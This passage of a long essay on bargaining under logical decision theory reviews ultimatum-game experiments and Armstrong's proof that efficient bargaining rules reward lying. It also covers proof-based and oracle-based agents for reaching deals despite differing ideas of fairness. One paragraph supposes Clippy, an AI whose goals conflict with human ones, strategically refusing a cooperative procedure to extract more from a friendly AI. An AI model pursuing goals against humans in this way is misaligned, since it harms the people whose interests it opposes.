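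The difficulty would disappear if nearly all capable agents adopted the fair policy. DiGiovanni doubts that two LDT agents would do so on the grounds that each sees its own choice as settling the other's. Two agents can follow the same decision theory and still differ in how they model the situation, what evidence they notice and how they approximate the ideal calculation, so one agent's choice to be fair need not settle the other's. There may also be no single best way to bargain for them to converge on, because how well a method works depends on the opponent, and agents with different histories may have learned from very different opponents. *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* also rejects the inference that superintelligent agents would be clever enough to coordinate, though it grants that it is usually sensible to expect them to solve problems that look impossible to us.

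A reader of DiGiovanni's post defends fair demands without relying on any such link between the agents. The reader argues that a player might read the other's code and see that it will refuse a high demand, or might conclude from experience that most agents accept only roughly fair deals. DiGiovanni replies that readable code helps a player committed to a high demand just as much, since the other player can see that commitment too. DiGiovanni also points out that a player might expect to meet some agents committed to high demands, which makes it risky to insist on fairness with everyone.

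The two sides disagree less than this exchange suggests. DiGiovanni expects fair demands to be more common than aggressive ones, because more kinds of agents will accept them, and thinks that smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict. They still disagree about how confident anyone can be in that outcome. An agent that loses little when bargaining fails, or that starts out strongly believing that others will back down, may find an aggressive demand worth the risk, and the acceptance curve gives it no reason to change that belief before it makes the demand.

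## Do people play the ultimatum game as these theories suggest?

Human Responders often refuse low offers, as an LDT Responder might, whereas a textbook Responder never would. But people refuse more often than Yudkowsky's acceptance curve requires, and some refuse even when the Proposer could not have offered more.

### The first experiments

The economist Werner Güth began planning the first ultimatum experiment in September 1977, after a workshop gave him 1,000 German marks for experiments. Güth and Kocher (2013), in *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments*, recall that he wanted the simplest possible bargaining game, played without face-to-face talks so that attraction or prior acquaintance couldn't affect the result. Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze published the results in 1982. The most common offer was an even split, and responders refused offers below about a third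 often enough to make such offers unprofitable.

Later results are mostly similar. According to Güth and Kocher's survey, Proposers offer 40–50% on average, and Responders almost always accept such offers. The acceptance rate falls quickly toward zero for offers below 20%. Given these refusals, a Proposer earns the most by offering either half or about 40%.

### How much each offer earns

The acceptance rates that Yudkowsky compares with LDT come from Calvillo and Burgeno's *Cognitive reflection predicts the acceptance of unfair ultimatum game offers* (2015). In their second study, 306 students at a Californian university each responded to 20 offers from a $10 pot, four of each amount from $1 to $5. The researchers told the students that some of them, chosen at random, would receive real money according to their decisions.

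The students then took a 17-question Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have tempting wrong answers. For example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents. The "high scorers" in the table are the 96 students who got at least five questions right. Yudkowsky read their acceptance rates off a graph, so those figures are approximate.

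| Offer | All students accept | Proposer expects | High scorers accept | Proposer expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 96% | $4.80 | 99% | $4.95 |
| $4 | 79% | $4.74 | 92% | $5.52 |
| $3 | 45% | $3.15 | 51% | $3.57 |
| $2 | 27% | $2.16 | 33% | $2.64 |
| $1 | 20% | $1.80 | 26% | $2.34 |

Against the average student, $5 is the best offer by 6 cents, which is too close to call because the standard error of the $4.74 figure alone is about 12 cents. Against high scorers, offering $4 earns 57 cents more on average than offering $5, which contradicts the LDT curve with a fair point of $5. On that curve, $4 would earn less than $5, so high scorers would accept $4 less than about 83% of the time. They may consider $4 fair, but on the corresponding curve they would accept $3 about 86% of the time, and they actually accept it 51% of the time.

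Both groups are much stricter than the curve at $3 and below. A Proposer who offers $3 instead of $5 loses about 2 cents on average against Yudkowsky's curve and $1.65 against the average student. Yudkowsky suggests that people may instead be trying to give the Proposer about as much, on average, as the Proposer offered them. Under that rule, a Responder would accept an offer q with probability q/(10 − q), which is 67% for $4, 43% for $3, 25% for $2 and 11% for $1. The rule fits well at $2 and $3, but the students accepted offers of $4 and $1 more often than it predicts.

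Yudkowsky explains the strictness as compensation for more lenient "doves", but the averages in the table already include any doves. Offering $3 would earn a Proposer less on average than offering $5 if the students as a group accepted $3 less than 69% of the time, and they accepted it 45% of the time. Deterring low offers therefore doesn't explain all of the strictness, unless people overestimate how many doves there are.

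Individuals also don't seem to randomize much. If every student had accepted each of the four $1 offers with an independent probability of 20%, the standard deviation of their individual acceptance rates would have been 0.20. If a fifth of the students had accepted all four offers and the rest none, it would have been 0.40. The actual figure was 0.38, so most students either accepted all of the $1 offers or refused them all. Even so, a Proposer who can't tell Responders apart faces the same odds as if each one randomized.

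The exact acceptance rates depend on the setup. In Calvillo and Burgeno's first study, 184 students from the same pool each received a single $2 offer, and 54% accepted, twice the rate in the second study. Even at that rate, a Proposer would earn only $4.34 on average by offering $2. More than 80% of the students in both studies were women, and most knew they might not be paid. Calvillo and Burgeno note that people refuse hypothetical offers more often than real ones, and small sums more often than large ones.

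The test scores also explain only about 2% of the variation in decisions. High scorers were more likely to accept offers of every size, and Calvillo and Burgeno suggest that the high scorers may simply have understood the game better.

### When the Proposer could not have offered more

LDT writers put more weight on an experiment by Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003), in *On the Nature of Fair Behavior*. They gave Proposers only two options. One was always to keep 8 points and give the Responder 2. The other option varied:

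- In one version, the Proposer could instead have split the points 5/5. Knowt's *The Ultimatum Game*, a set of student notes, gives the refusal rate for the 8/2 offer as 44%.
- In another, the alternative was 2 points for the Proposer and 8 for the Responder. The notes give a refusal rate of 27%.
- In a third, the Proposer could instead have kept all 10 points. Only 9% of Responders refused 8/2, according to *Fairness overrides reputation*, a later study with the same design.

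For an LDT Responder, refusing 2 points makes sense only if a Proposer who predicted the refusal would have offered more. In the third version, the Proposer could not have offered more, so the Responder should accept. Yudkowsky concludes that people's behavior suggestively resembles that of algorithms that know other algorithms are reasoning about them.

The result is a problem for *inequity aversion*, the theory that people dislike unequal outcomes. In a model by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, a player who gets less than the other subtracts α times the difference from their own payoff, where α measures how much they mind being behind. Accepting 8/2 is then worth 2 − 6α, so the Responder refuses if α is above 1/3. This calculation does not include the Proposer's other option, so the refusal rate should be the same in all three versions of the game.

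But the third version is also awkward for LDT. Some people refused 8/2 even though the only alternative was to get nothing. *Fairness overrides reputation* reports that almost 28% did so when the economist Matthias Sutter ran the same game. In the working-paper version of their study, Falk and colleagues favor models that include both the intentions behind an offer and preferences about how the money is divided.

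The second version is a sharper test. Suppose Responders care only about money and want a Proposer who predicts them to choose the better offer. When the alternative is 5/5, they have to refuse 8/2 more than 37.5% of the time, because otherwise the Proposer averages at least 5 points from it. When the alternative is 2/8, they have to refuse it more than 75% of the time, but getting the better offer gains them 6 points instead of 3. People who reasoned this way would refuse more often in the second version, but actual Responders refused less often. An LDT account can explain this only by adding that people don't think they are entitled to 8 points, which relies on a notion of fairness that LDT does not supply.

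### Reciprocity

*A theory of reciprocity* (Falk and Fischbacher, 2006) explains the same pattern more directly. In its model, people like to reward kindness and punish unkindness, even at a cost to themselves. The kindness of an offer is the Responder's payoff minus the Proposer's (−6 for an 8/2 split), multiplied by an intention factor between 0 and 1. For an unkind offer, this factor is 1 if the Proposer could reasonably have been more generous, and lower otherwise.

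Falk and Fischbacher based this on a questionnaire in which 111 students in Zurich rated hypothetical divisions of 10 Swiss francs from −100 (most unkind) to +100 (most kind). When the other person could have offered any amount, the average rating for 8/2 was −72. It rose to −48 when the only alternative was 2/8, and to −9 when every alternative was worse for the student. The refusal rates of 44%, 27% and 9% follow the same order. When the other person had no choice, students still rated 8/2 at −32, so they also minded the outcome itself.

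Unfair offers set by a random device help to separate reciprocity from LDT. Falk and Fischbacher report that people punish these offers less than ones a person chose, but some still punish them. An LDT Responder would have no reason to, just as a farmer would have no reason to refuse a poor harvest. Reciprocity based purely on intentions doesn't explain these punishments either, which is why Falk and Fischbacher keep the intention factor above zero.

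Reacting to intentions doesn't seem to require sophisticated reasoning. In *Outcomes versus intentions*, Sutter finds that children and teenagers also consider which other offers the Proposer could have made, although they refuse unequal offers much more often than university students do.

### Reputation, anger and norms

Another explanation is that refusing low offers builds a reputation for toughness. Yudkowsky accepts that people may want such a reputation, and describes it as a reputation for acting like an LDT agent whose rationality is known. Refusals in one-shot, anonymous experiments count against deliberate reputation-building, because they can't build a reputation there. But people may refuse out of a habit that helps them in ordinary life, and the refusals fit this explanation as well as they fit LDT.

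Refusing may also be an angry reaction that people overcome if they have time to think. Calvillo and Burgeno cite experiments in which time pressure, lack of sleep and alcohol led to more refusals, while a ten-minute delay led to fewer. The evidence is mixed, since disrupting a brain region involved in self-control made people refuse fewer unfair offers. In a large internet experiment, Oechssler, Roider and Schmitz (2008) made some Responders wait 24 hours. The wait reduced refusals when the players were dividing lottery tickets for large prizes, but not when they were dividing cash. A Responder who refused on a considered policy would have no reason to change their mind overnight. But an instinct that evolved because it deters low offers could well weaken in that time, so these results count mainly against the idea that people consciously reason as LDT recommends.

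*Changing behaviour under unfairness* (Arioli, Lucchetti and Valente, 2024) models how such an instinct could survive. Some Proposers make a fair offer and the rest make an unfair one, while some Responders accept everything and the rest refuse unfair offers. Strategies that earn more than average become more common. If the fair offer is $5 and the unfair one is $2, the unfair offer earns Proposers more on average only when more than 5/8 of Responders accept everything.

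Responders who accept everything earn more as long as anyone makes unfair offers, so their share of the population keeps growing. If enough Responders accept everything at the start, eventually all Proposers make unfair offers and all Responders accept them. If few enough do at the start, unfair Proposers disappear first. Refusers then earn as much as Responders who accept everything, and at least 3/8 of Responders remain refusers.

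The threshold of 5/8 is also the probability of accepting $2 on Yudkowsky's curve with an exponent of 1. At that rate, a Proposer earns the same amount on average by offering $2 or $5. But in Arioli and colleagues' model, players don't predict each other's reasoning. Their result also holds whatever amount counts as fair, provided it is above the unfair offer, so evolution could support many different norms.

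Norms vary between societies. CORE Econ's *Unit 4 Strategic interactions and social dilemmas*, a textbook chapter, reports that about 90% of both Kenyan farmers and American students accept offers of 40%. In Papua New Guinea, however, people often refuse offers of more than half. LDT gives a Responder no reason to refuse an offer above its fair point. Fehr and Schmidt's model of inequity aversion doesn't explain these refusals either, because its players never dislike being ahead so much that they would rather get nothing. A local norm about accepting large gifts could explain them.

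How players get their roles also affects what they offer. Güth and Kocher describe experiments in which players bid for the roles at auction. The Proposer role sold for about twice as much as the Responder role, and Proposers then typically offered about a third of the sum instead of half.

### People cannot read each other's algorithms

The main weakness of the LDT reading is that people don't know each other's algorithms. In an anonymous experiment, the Proposer knows at most how people generally respond, not how this Responder will. One person's refusal affects the offer, in LDT's sense, only if that person's decision is closely linked to the decisions of the people who taught the Proposer what to expect. The students in Calvillo and Burgeno's study had very different policies, which suggests that the link is weak.

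A 2012 study by Toshio Yamagishi and colleagues found that refusing unfair offers was unrelated to behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If people refused because they saw their choices as linked to those of similar people, we would expect refusers to cooperate more in that game.

Proposers don't respond to predictions as precisely as the theory assumes, either. In *On the Stochasticity of Ultimatum Games* (2022), Qi, Xu and colleagues had people make offers to a computer and told some of them the exact probability that it would accept each offer. The lowest offer earned the most on average, but these Proposers still offered substantially more. People who were very risk-averse or did badly on a test of handling probabilities made higher offers than others. Generous offers are therefore not good evidence that Proposers have worked out their best reply, and few people would notice the one-cent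 differences on Yudkowsky's curve.

Yudkowsky acknowledges that people lack common knowledge of each other's code. One of his replies is that they may have a good sense of what kinds of people they are likely to meet. Another is that people may have evolved to follow something like the LDT equilibrium by instinct. The second reply is plausible, but it makes the LDT reading hard to distinguish from an evolved norm of reciprocity. A better test would vary how accurately Proposers can predict individual Responders while keeping the available offers the same. If people reason as LDT recommends, they should refuse low offers more often when they know that the Proposer can predict them.

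## Can agents with different ideas of fairness still reach a deal?

When two players honestly disagree about what is fair, the acceptance curve makes some of their deals fail, and they lose money. A rule that considered both players' views and always found a deal on the Pareto frontier would avoid that loss. But the researcher Stuart Armstrong proved that any even-handed rule of this kind sometimes gives players a reason to misstate their views.

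### Efficient rules reward lying

In *in the pareto world liars prosper*, Armstrong considers rules that take two players' reported utilities for a set of options and select an option or a lottery between options. Suppose a rule meets two conditions:

- Going by the reports, the outcome is always on the Pareto frontier.
- If the reports are symmetric between the players, so is the outcome.

Then in at least one case, a player gains by lying about its own utilities.

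The proof needs only five options and two cases. In the table, player X's utility comes first and player Y's second.

| Option | True utilities, case 1 | Reports when one player lies | True utilities, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| B | 0.95, 0.95 | 0.95, 0.4 | 0.6, 0.4 |
| C | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| D | 0.6, 0.6 | 0.6, 0.6 | 0.4, 0.6 |
| E | 0.55, 0.55 | 0.55, 0.55 | 0.55, 0.55 |

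The true utilities are symmetric in both cases, so if both players are honest, the rule has to select B in case 1, where each gets 0.95, and E in case 2, where each gets 0.55.

Suppose that in case 1, Y claims B is worth only 0.4 to it, and that in case 2, X claims B is worth 0.95 to it and D is worth 0.6. Each lie produces the reports in the middle column, so the rule must respond the same way to both. On those reports, the Pareto frontier consists of lotteries between A and B and lotteries between B and C.

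Whatever the rule does with these reports, one of the two players gains by lying. If the rule gives A any chance, Y gains by lying in case 1, because Y really gets a mixture of 1 and 0.95. Otherwise the rule selects B or a lottery between B and C, and X gains by lying in case 2, because X really gets at least 0.6 instead of 0.55.

Lying works only if the liar knows the other player's utilities and the false report goes undetected. Rules that allow outcomes off the Pareto frontier can remove the incentive to lie. In Armstrong's example, the winner of a coin toss chooses the outcome. The winner has no reason to lie, but in case 1 each player then averages 0.5 instead of 0.95.

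A commenter connects the result to the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem in economics, which covers sales like that of the used car. Suppose the buyer and the seller each keep secret what the car is worth to them, and neither knows whether a sale makes sense. Then no voluntary arrangement can guarantee, without outside money, that the car is sold if and only if the buyer values it more than the seller does.

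Armstrong's proof shows only that lying helps the liar in some cases, but *Even with default points, systems remain exploitable* (Armstrong 2013) shows how bad the problem can get. The two best-known formulas for a fair bargain, the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions, select only outcomes that both players prefer to no deal. A liar who knows both players' preferences can pick any such outcome and claim that all the others are worse than no deal, which leaves the formula nothing else to select. In the $10 game, a Responder who convincingly claimed to prefer no deal to any offer below $9 would get $9. If the Proposer told the matching lie, both would get nothing. Armstrong's *Lying in negotiations* extends this to bargaining solutions in general. A liar can pretend to be whichever kind of player would have got the best deal from the other player.

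In the $10 game as defined here, both players want only money and everyone knows it, so they have no preferences to lie about, but they can still exaggerate their fair points. Suppose a rule asks each player what share it considers its due and always divides the full $10. If the Responder can never gain by changing its claim, its share cannot depend on that claim. Likewise, the Proposer's share cannot depend on its own claim. Because the two shares add up to $10, the split must then be the same whatever the players say. Any rule that takes their views into account must therefore reward exaggeration or sometimes waste money.

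Reading each other's source code would help players catch false reports about preferences. It would help less with fair points, because a programmer who expects to gain by it can write a program that really does treat $9 as its fair share.

### Accepting less if the other side gets less too

Yudkowsky proposes wasting some money, but less than a flat refusal would. *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013) explains the proposal with a four-round Prisoner's Dilemma, whose payoffs differ from those used earlier. In each round, both players get 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. The players know each other's source code, so they can make binding agreements as two FairBots do.

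If you and the other player make no deal and both defect in every round, the payoffs are (8, 8), with yours first. If you both always cooperate, the payoffs are (12, 12), which you consider fair. The other player might instead offer to cooperate in three rounds and defect in one, as long as you cooperate in all four. You would then get 3 × 3 + 0 = 9, and the other player would get 3 × 3 + 5 = 14.

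Yudkowsky thinks a rational agent should obviously refuse (9, 14), even though accepting would earn it one point more than (8, 8). Otherwise, anyone who knew the agent's code would offer it only (9, 14) instead of (12, 12).

Now suppose the other player sincerely thinks that (11, 13) is fair. If you accepted this, you would reward people for skewing their ideas of fairness. But you could safely accept (10, 11). The other player gets 11, less than the 12 it could have had by agreeing with you, so it has gained nothing by insisting on its own view. From the other player's side, you get 10 instead of the 11 it thinks you deserve, so you have gained nothing either. Both of you still do better than with (8, 8). (With these payoffs, (11, 13) is actually just out of reach, because a player who gets 13 leaves at most 10.5 for the other. The argument works equally well with 10.5.)

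The rule is to accept less than your fair share only if the other side also gets less than you think is fair for it. If bargaining fails, the rule is likewise to accept less than your Nash equilibrium payoff only if the other side gets less than its own Nash equilibrium payoff. Yudkowsky notes that this rules out giving in to blackmail.

To apply the rule, each player lists deals, starting with the one it considers fair and making each later deal worse for both players. Yudkowsky's example starts with (100, 100), (98, 99), (96, 98). At each step, the player with this list loses two points and the other loses one. The other player has its own list, and unless one of them has a very skewed idea of fairness, they should find a deal somewhere in between. Yudkowsky suggests that the lists might stop well above the no-deal payoffs, which remain the last resort.

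Suppose both players in the $10 game think they deserve $6, and each gives up a dollar of its own for every 10 cents it takes from the other. With the Proposer's payoff first, the Proposer's list of deals is ($6, $4), ($5, $3.90), ($4, $3.80) and so on. The Responder's is ($4, $6), ($3.90, $5), ($3.80, $4) and so on. If we fill in the steps between these deals, the lists cross where each player gets about $3.78. The players can produce this result if the Proposer offers $5 and the Responder accepts about 76% of the time.

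A player who exaggerates its claim ends up with less. If the Responder raised its claim from $6 to $9, the lists would cross at about $0.44 for the Proposer and $3.44 for the Responder. The Responder would lose 33 cents and the Proposer $3.33. A steeper penalty deters exaggeration more but also costs honest players more. At the rate in Yudkowsky's example, two players who each claimed $6 would end up with $2 each.

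The penalty also has to account for the other side's alternatives. A seller might respond to a buyer's low price by offering only half as many paperclips at that price. This doesn't punish the buyer if another seller makes the same offer, because the buyer can get the full quantity at the low price by buying half from each.

Yudkowsky takes the fair point as given and calls its source "magical". Different players' utilities have no common scale, since doubling all of a player's utilities changes none of its choices. So (12, 12) is not an equal split in any absolute sense. Dollars provide a common scale in the ultimatum game, but players can still disagree about how many dollars each deserves.

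### Giving each side what the other thinks it is due

In the comments on Yudkowsky's post, Armstrong suggested a version without the penalty. Each player names the split it considers fair, and each gets what the other player thinks it should get. If both claim $6 of the $10, each thinks the other deserves $4, so both get $4. They could agree on an offer of $5 that the Responder accepts 80% of the time, which gives each player $4 on average.

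The table compares this method with the other two when both players make the same claim. Under random refusal, the Proposer offers what it considers fair and the Responder follows the acceptance curve, without the tiny extra penalty. The table lists the Proposer's average first.

| Each player claims | Random refusal | Lists with 10-cent penalties | Armstrong's variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | $4.00 and $2.67 | $3.78 each | $4 each |
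| $7 | $3.00 and $1.29 | $2.56 each | $3 each |
| $8 | $2.00 and $0.50 | $1.33 each | $2 each |
| $9 | $1.00 and $0.11 | $0.11 each | $1 each |

Armstrong's variant never does worse than random refusal here, and it leaves the Responder much better off. Random refusal keeps the Proposer's split, whereas Armstrong's variant moves to a split between the two fair points, so fewer deals have to fail.

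The variant is consistent with Armstrong's impossibility result because its outcome is usually below the Pareto frontier. As long as the claims add up to at least $10, a player's claim affects only what the other player gets, so neither player gains by exaggerating.

But an agent that exaggerates its claim loses nothing either. A Responder who raises its claim from $6 to $9 still gets $4, while the Proposer drops from $4 to $1. One commenter considers this a serious flaw and imagines "pirates", who choose the outcome that is worst for the other player whenever several are equally good for themselves. Under standard game theory, pirates are perfectly rational. A slight grudge or a small error could also lead an ordinary agent to exaggerate, since it has nothing at stake. With Yudkowsky's lists, a pirate would have to give up some of its own money to do this harm, though the amount can be tiny.

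An indifferent player could also threaten to raise its claim unless the other side lowered its own, since carrying out the threat would not reduce its own payoff. Armstrong agreed that this was possible, especially if the players can negotiate first, but replied that every system has this weakness. For example, even when a coin toss decides who dictates the outcome, a player can promise to be a kinder dictator if the other makes the same promise.

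Armstrong's variant is the special case of Yudkowsky's proposal in which the penalty is zero, so the two are closer than the argument over pirates may suggest. The critic of the variant thinks that agents who fully trusted each other's code could let the penalty shrink toward zero, and calls punishing unfairness the "training wheels" of cooperation. A small penalty seems reasonable for agents who are less sure of each other. With a penalty of 10 cents on the dollar, two players who each claim $6 lose only 22 cents more apiece than they would with no penalty.

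Another commenter suggests giving the money that would otherwise be wasted to a third player. If the first two each claim $6, they get $4 each and the third player gets the remaining $2. The first two still gain nothing by exaggerating, but one of them could secretly bribe the third player to share the extra money. The idea also fails if everyone available already has a stake in the deal, because nobody is left to take the surplus.

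### Finding the deal by proof

Yudkowsky's rule determines which deals a player should accept, but two programs still need a way to find a deal that both accept. *Modal bargaining agents*, a construction from 2015, find one by searching for proofs. They use Armstrong's version without the penalty, in which an agent accepts a deal if the other player gets no more than that player would get at the agent's own fair point.

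Suppose two agents, X and Y, can reach (2, 3), (3, 2), the no-deal outcome (0, 0), or any lottery between these, where X's payoff is listed first. X thinks (3, 2) is fair, so it accepts any deal that gives Y at most 2. Y thinks (2, 3) is fair, so it accepts any deal that gives X at most 2. The best deal that both accept is (2, 2).

To find it, they go through a shared list of candidate deals, most efficient first: (3, 2), (2, 3), (2, 2). They use a stronger proof system for each deal than for the one before, starting with PA+1, which PrudentBot also used. PA+2 adds the axiom that PA+1 is consistent, and so on.

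1. X looks for a proof in PA+1 that Y will do its part in (3, 2). Y skips this deal because it gives X too much, so X finds no proof.
2. Y looks for a proof in PA+2 that X will do its part in (2, 3). X skips this deal, so Y finds no proof.
3. Both look for proofs in PA+3 that the other will do its part in (2, 2). By Löb's theorem, both find one, and each gets 2.

The agents need stronger proof systems at later steps because an agent reaches (2, 2) only if its earlier search failed. As with PrudentBot, proving that a search failed requires an extra consistency axiom.

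In the $10 game, the agents can list all pairs of whole-dollar average payoffs of at least $1 each, starting with those that add up to $10, then $9, then $8. If both agents claim $6, each accepts only deals that leave the other with at most $4. None of the nine pairs that add up to $10 or the eight that add up to $9 is acceptable to both. Among those that add up to $8, they both accept only ($4, $4). If the agents list the pairs with each total in order of the Proposer's payoff, highest first, this is the 21st deal, so they make it with proofs in PA+21.

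This fixes part of the problem with the earlier proof-based agents, whose split depended on the order in which they tried their policies. Here, the order of deals with the same total doesn't matter as long as the claims add up to at least $10, because both agents accept only one of the deals with the highest total they can reach. But they still have to use the same order. If the Proposer looked for ($4, $4) with proofs in PA+21 and the Responder looked for it in PA+24, they would consider that deal at different steps and could fail to agree on it.

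Agents don't need a shared list if each draws candidate deals at random from those it accepts, strongly favoring deals that are good for itself. Over a very large number of draws, each with a new proof level, their first match is likely to be close to the deal they would have found with a shared list. They still have to number their attempts the same way and describe the deals in compatible terms.

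Generosity causes a different problem. Suppose each player claims only $4 and thinks the other deserves $6. Both would accept offers of $4, $5 and $6, all of which are on the Pareto frontier. The agents settle on whichever of these comes first on their list. The offer is $4 if the list starts with the deals best for the Proposer, and $6 if it starts at the other end, so the players have to bargain over the list. The Responder could also gain by raising its claim to $6, which would leave $6 as the only efficient offer that both accept. Two generous players therefore face the original bargaining problem again on a smaller scale, and they can gain by exaggerating their claims, as Armstrong's result would lead one to expect.

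One proposed fix is for the players to give up the whole overlap between their acceptable deals, so that neither could gain by influencing which deal they choose. Under this rule, two people dividing a dollar who each wanted the other to have all of it would have to destroy the dollar.

### Finding the deal by overlapping ideas of fairness

*Cooperative oracles*, a construction from 2017, replace the proof search with a hypothetical oracle that tells programs how other programs will behave, even though those programs consult the same oracle. Each player has a *fair set*, which contains every outcome that does not exploit it by its own standard of fairness. The players settle on an outcome that is Pareto-best among those in every player's fair set.

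Fair sets could easily fail to overlap, so the construction places two conditions on them. A player must have some response it considers fair whatever the other players do, and its fair responses must not change abruptly when the others' behavior changes slightly. Under these conditions, Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which economists also use to prove that Nash equilibria exist, guarantees that the sets overlap and that the overlap contains a Pareto-best outcome.

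For a worked example, take a Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other player 2. If the first player cooperates with probability p and the second with probability q, the first gets 2q − p and the second gets 2p − q. Each player thinks it should only have to cooperate 90% of the time while the other always cooperates. At that fair point, it would get 2 − 0.9 = 1.1 and the other 1.8 − 1 = 0.8. For every unit by which it falls short of 1.1, it insists that the other player fall at least 0.1 short of 0.8. The first player therefore considers an outcome fair if

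0.8 − (2p − q) ≥ 0.1 × (1.1 − (2q − p)), or p ≤ (40q + 23)/70.

The second player's condition is the same with p and q exchanged. The best outcome that meets both conditions is p = q = 23/30, so each player cooperates about 77% of the time and gets about 0.77. Each would have got 1 if both had considered full cooperation fair, and 0 if both had insisted on their own fair points and defected otherwise.

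The ultimatum game meets the restriction on fair sets if each player claims $6 and uses the 10-cent penalty. The Responder can refuse every offer, which leaves both players with nothing and so exploits nobody. The Proposer can always offer $1, which never gives the Responder more than the Proposer considers fair. The best point in the overlap gives each player $3.78, the same result that Yudkowsky's lists produce. The players do not need to agree on an order for the deals, because the oracle coordinates them.

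But the overlap can contain many Pareto-best outcomes. In the same Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose the second player always cooperates and considers every outcome in which it cooperates fair. The first player considers an outcome fair if the second gets no more than the first. Every outcome in which the second player cooperates is then in both fair sets. The first player prefers to defect, while the second prefers that the first cooperate, so all of these outcomes are Pareto-best. The construction picks one arbitrarily. In the $10 game, the same would happen if each player claimed only $4.

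Modal bargaining agents need a shared list of deals and matching proof levels, while cooperative oracles need every player to consult the same oracle. Both take the fair points as inputs, so neither explains why a player should consider $5 or $6 its fair share. But they show that players can avoid losing everything without agreeing on a fair split. With no penalty, even two players who each claimed $9 would get $1 each instead of nothing.

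### Why a player might stay out

All of these results assume that both players use the procedure. DiGiovanni argues in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* that a player may do better by staying out. In one example, Clippy, an AI whose goals conflict with human ones, bargains with Friendly, an AI whose goals do not. Clippy is confident that Friendly will back down without the procedure, and would not lose much in a conflict anyway. Clippy stays out because, if it joined, Friendly would know that they would avoid the worst outcome and could demand more at less risk. DiGiovanni suspects that Clippy should not be so confident, but thinks that showing this would take a separate argument.

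Suppose the Proposer in the $10 game plans to offer $4. It thinks that without the procedure, the Responder would accept 90% of the time and hold out for $6 otherwise, so it expects 0.9 × $6 = $5.40. Now suppose both can join Armstrong's variant, and the Proposer claims $6 there. It gets $6 if the Responder claims $4, and $4 if the Responder claims $6. If the Responder still claims $4 90% of the time, the Proposer expects 0.9 × $6 + 0.1 × $4 = $5.80, so it gains 40 cents by joining.

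But joining the procedure changes the Responder's incentives. Without it, refusing a Proposer's firm offer of $4 costs the Responder the whole $4. With it, claiming $6 costs nothing, or 22 cents with the 10-cent penalty, and the Responder may get more if the Proposer is generous. If the Responder therefore always claims $6, the Proposer gets only $4. The Proposer gains by joining only if the chance that the Responder claims $6 is below 30%.

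One solution is for the Responder to commit to claiming no more than it would have if the Proposer had stayed out. DiGiovanni calls this *participation independence* in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026). The Proposer would then gain by joining, but it has to be able to trust the commitment. Checking this commitment is harder than checking an ordinary promise, because the Proposer needs to know what the Responder would have claimed in a situation that never arises. If the Responder's program calculates its claim, the Proposer might be able to work this out from the code. But if a programmer chose the claim after learning that the procedure would be available, the code may not reveal what the programmer would otherwise have chosen.

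Participation independence also does not address players who choose to stay out. *Taboo “equilibrium”*, an essay from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, considers a program that makes an initial demand and lowers it if the two sides' demands are incompatible. Such a program seems to make conflict less likely with no downside. But anyone who can read it has a reason to demand more from it than from a program that never lowers its demand. A player who expects this may prefer to keep an unconditional demand and risk getting nothing.

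Yudkowsky's rule is less vulnerable to this than a program that simply concedes, because a player who follows it never lets the other side gain by demanding more. But like the acceptance curve, the rule deters only players who know about it before they choose their demands. Others may rely on a rough sign, such as whether the other side is willing to compromise at all. Renegotiation programs address part of the problem by offering a better fallback only to opponents who would have made the same demands without it.

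## Where could the fair split come from?

The acceptance curve and the methods for trading across different fair points both require each player to already have a fair point. If every careful reasoner arrived at the same fair split, two LDT players could both start from it and lose nothing. Economists have proposed several formulas for such a split since 1950. The best-known ones all give $5 in the $10 game as defined so far, but they give different splits once the players value money differently.

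### Equal shares of what?

Unlike dollars, utilities don't give the players a common scale. In *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), the mathematician John Nash starts from the fact that if a function u describes someone's preferences, so does au + b, for any positive a and any b. We can fix b by giving "no deal" a utility of zero, but a remains arbitrary.

Suppose both players value money linearly, and we look for the split of $10 that gives them equal utility. If a dollar counts as one unit of utility for each player, the offer is $5. If a dollar counts as four units for the Responder and one for the Proposer, the offer is $2, which gives each player eight units. If a dollar counts as a quarter of a unit for the Responder and one for the Proposer, the offer is $8. The offer changes even though the Responder's preferences are the same in all three cases. Maximizing total utility has the same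 problem, since the whole $10 goes to whichever player's dollars count for more.

Nash illustrates this with two people who barter. Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in return for a pen, a toy and a knife. On the scales in the example, Bill gains 12 units and Jack gains 5. The scales are arbitrary, so this doesn't mean Bill got the better deal. If we tripled all of Jack's numbers, Jack would seem to be ahead.

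One could put everyone's utilities on a standard scale, for instance by giving them equal variance across the possible outcomes, and choose the outcome with the highest total. Treutlein (2023) argues against this in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, a study of cooperation between agents who cannot communicate. In Treutlein's example, one player can give up 1 unit to provide the other with 3, but the other has nothing useful to give back. The two utilities already have the same variance, so the standardized total is highest if the first player makes the sacrifice, even though that player would do better with no deal. Treutlein therefore prefers rules that pick an outcome directly and leave nobody worse off than with no deal.

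### Three formulas that give $5

The Nash solution is such a rule. Let x be the Proposer's utility and y the Responder's, both zero if there is no deal. The solution is the possible outcome with the largest product, x × y. Doubling the Responder's utilities doubles every product, so the same outcome still has the largest one.

Nash shows that this is the only rule that ignores such changes of scale and also meets three conditions:

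- No other outcome is better for both players.
- If the options are symmetric between the players, so is the outcome. Nash takes this to express equal bargaining skill.
- Removing options that the players would not have chosen anyway makes no difference. Economists call this *independence of irrelevant alternatives*.

The proof starts by rescaling the utilities so that the outcome with the largest product becomes (1, 1). No option can then have utilities that add up to more than 2, because a lottery between that option and (1, 1) would have a product above 1. The next step is to consider a larger, symmetric set that contains all of these options and respects the same limit. The first two conditions imply that the solution for this larger set is (1, 1). By the third condition, (1, 1) is still the solution after the added options are removed.

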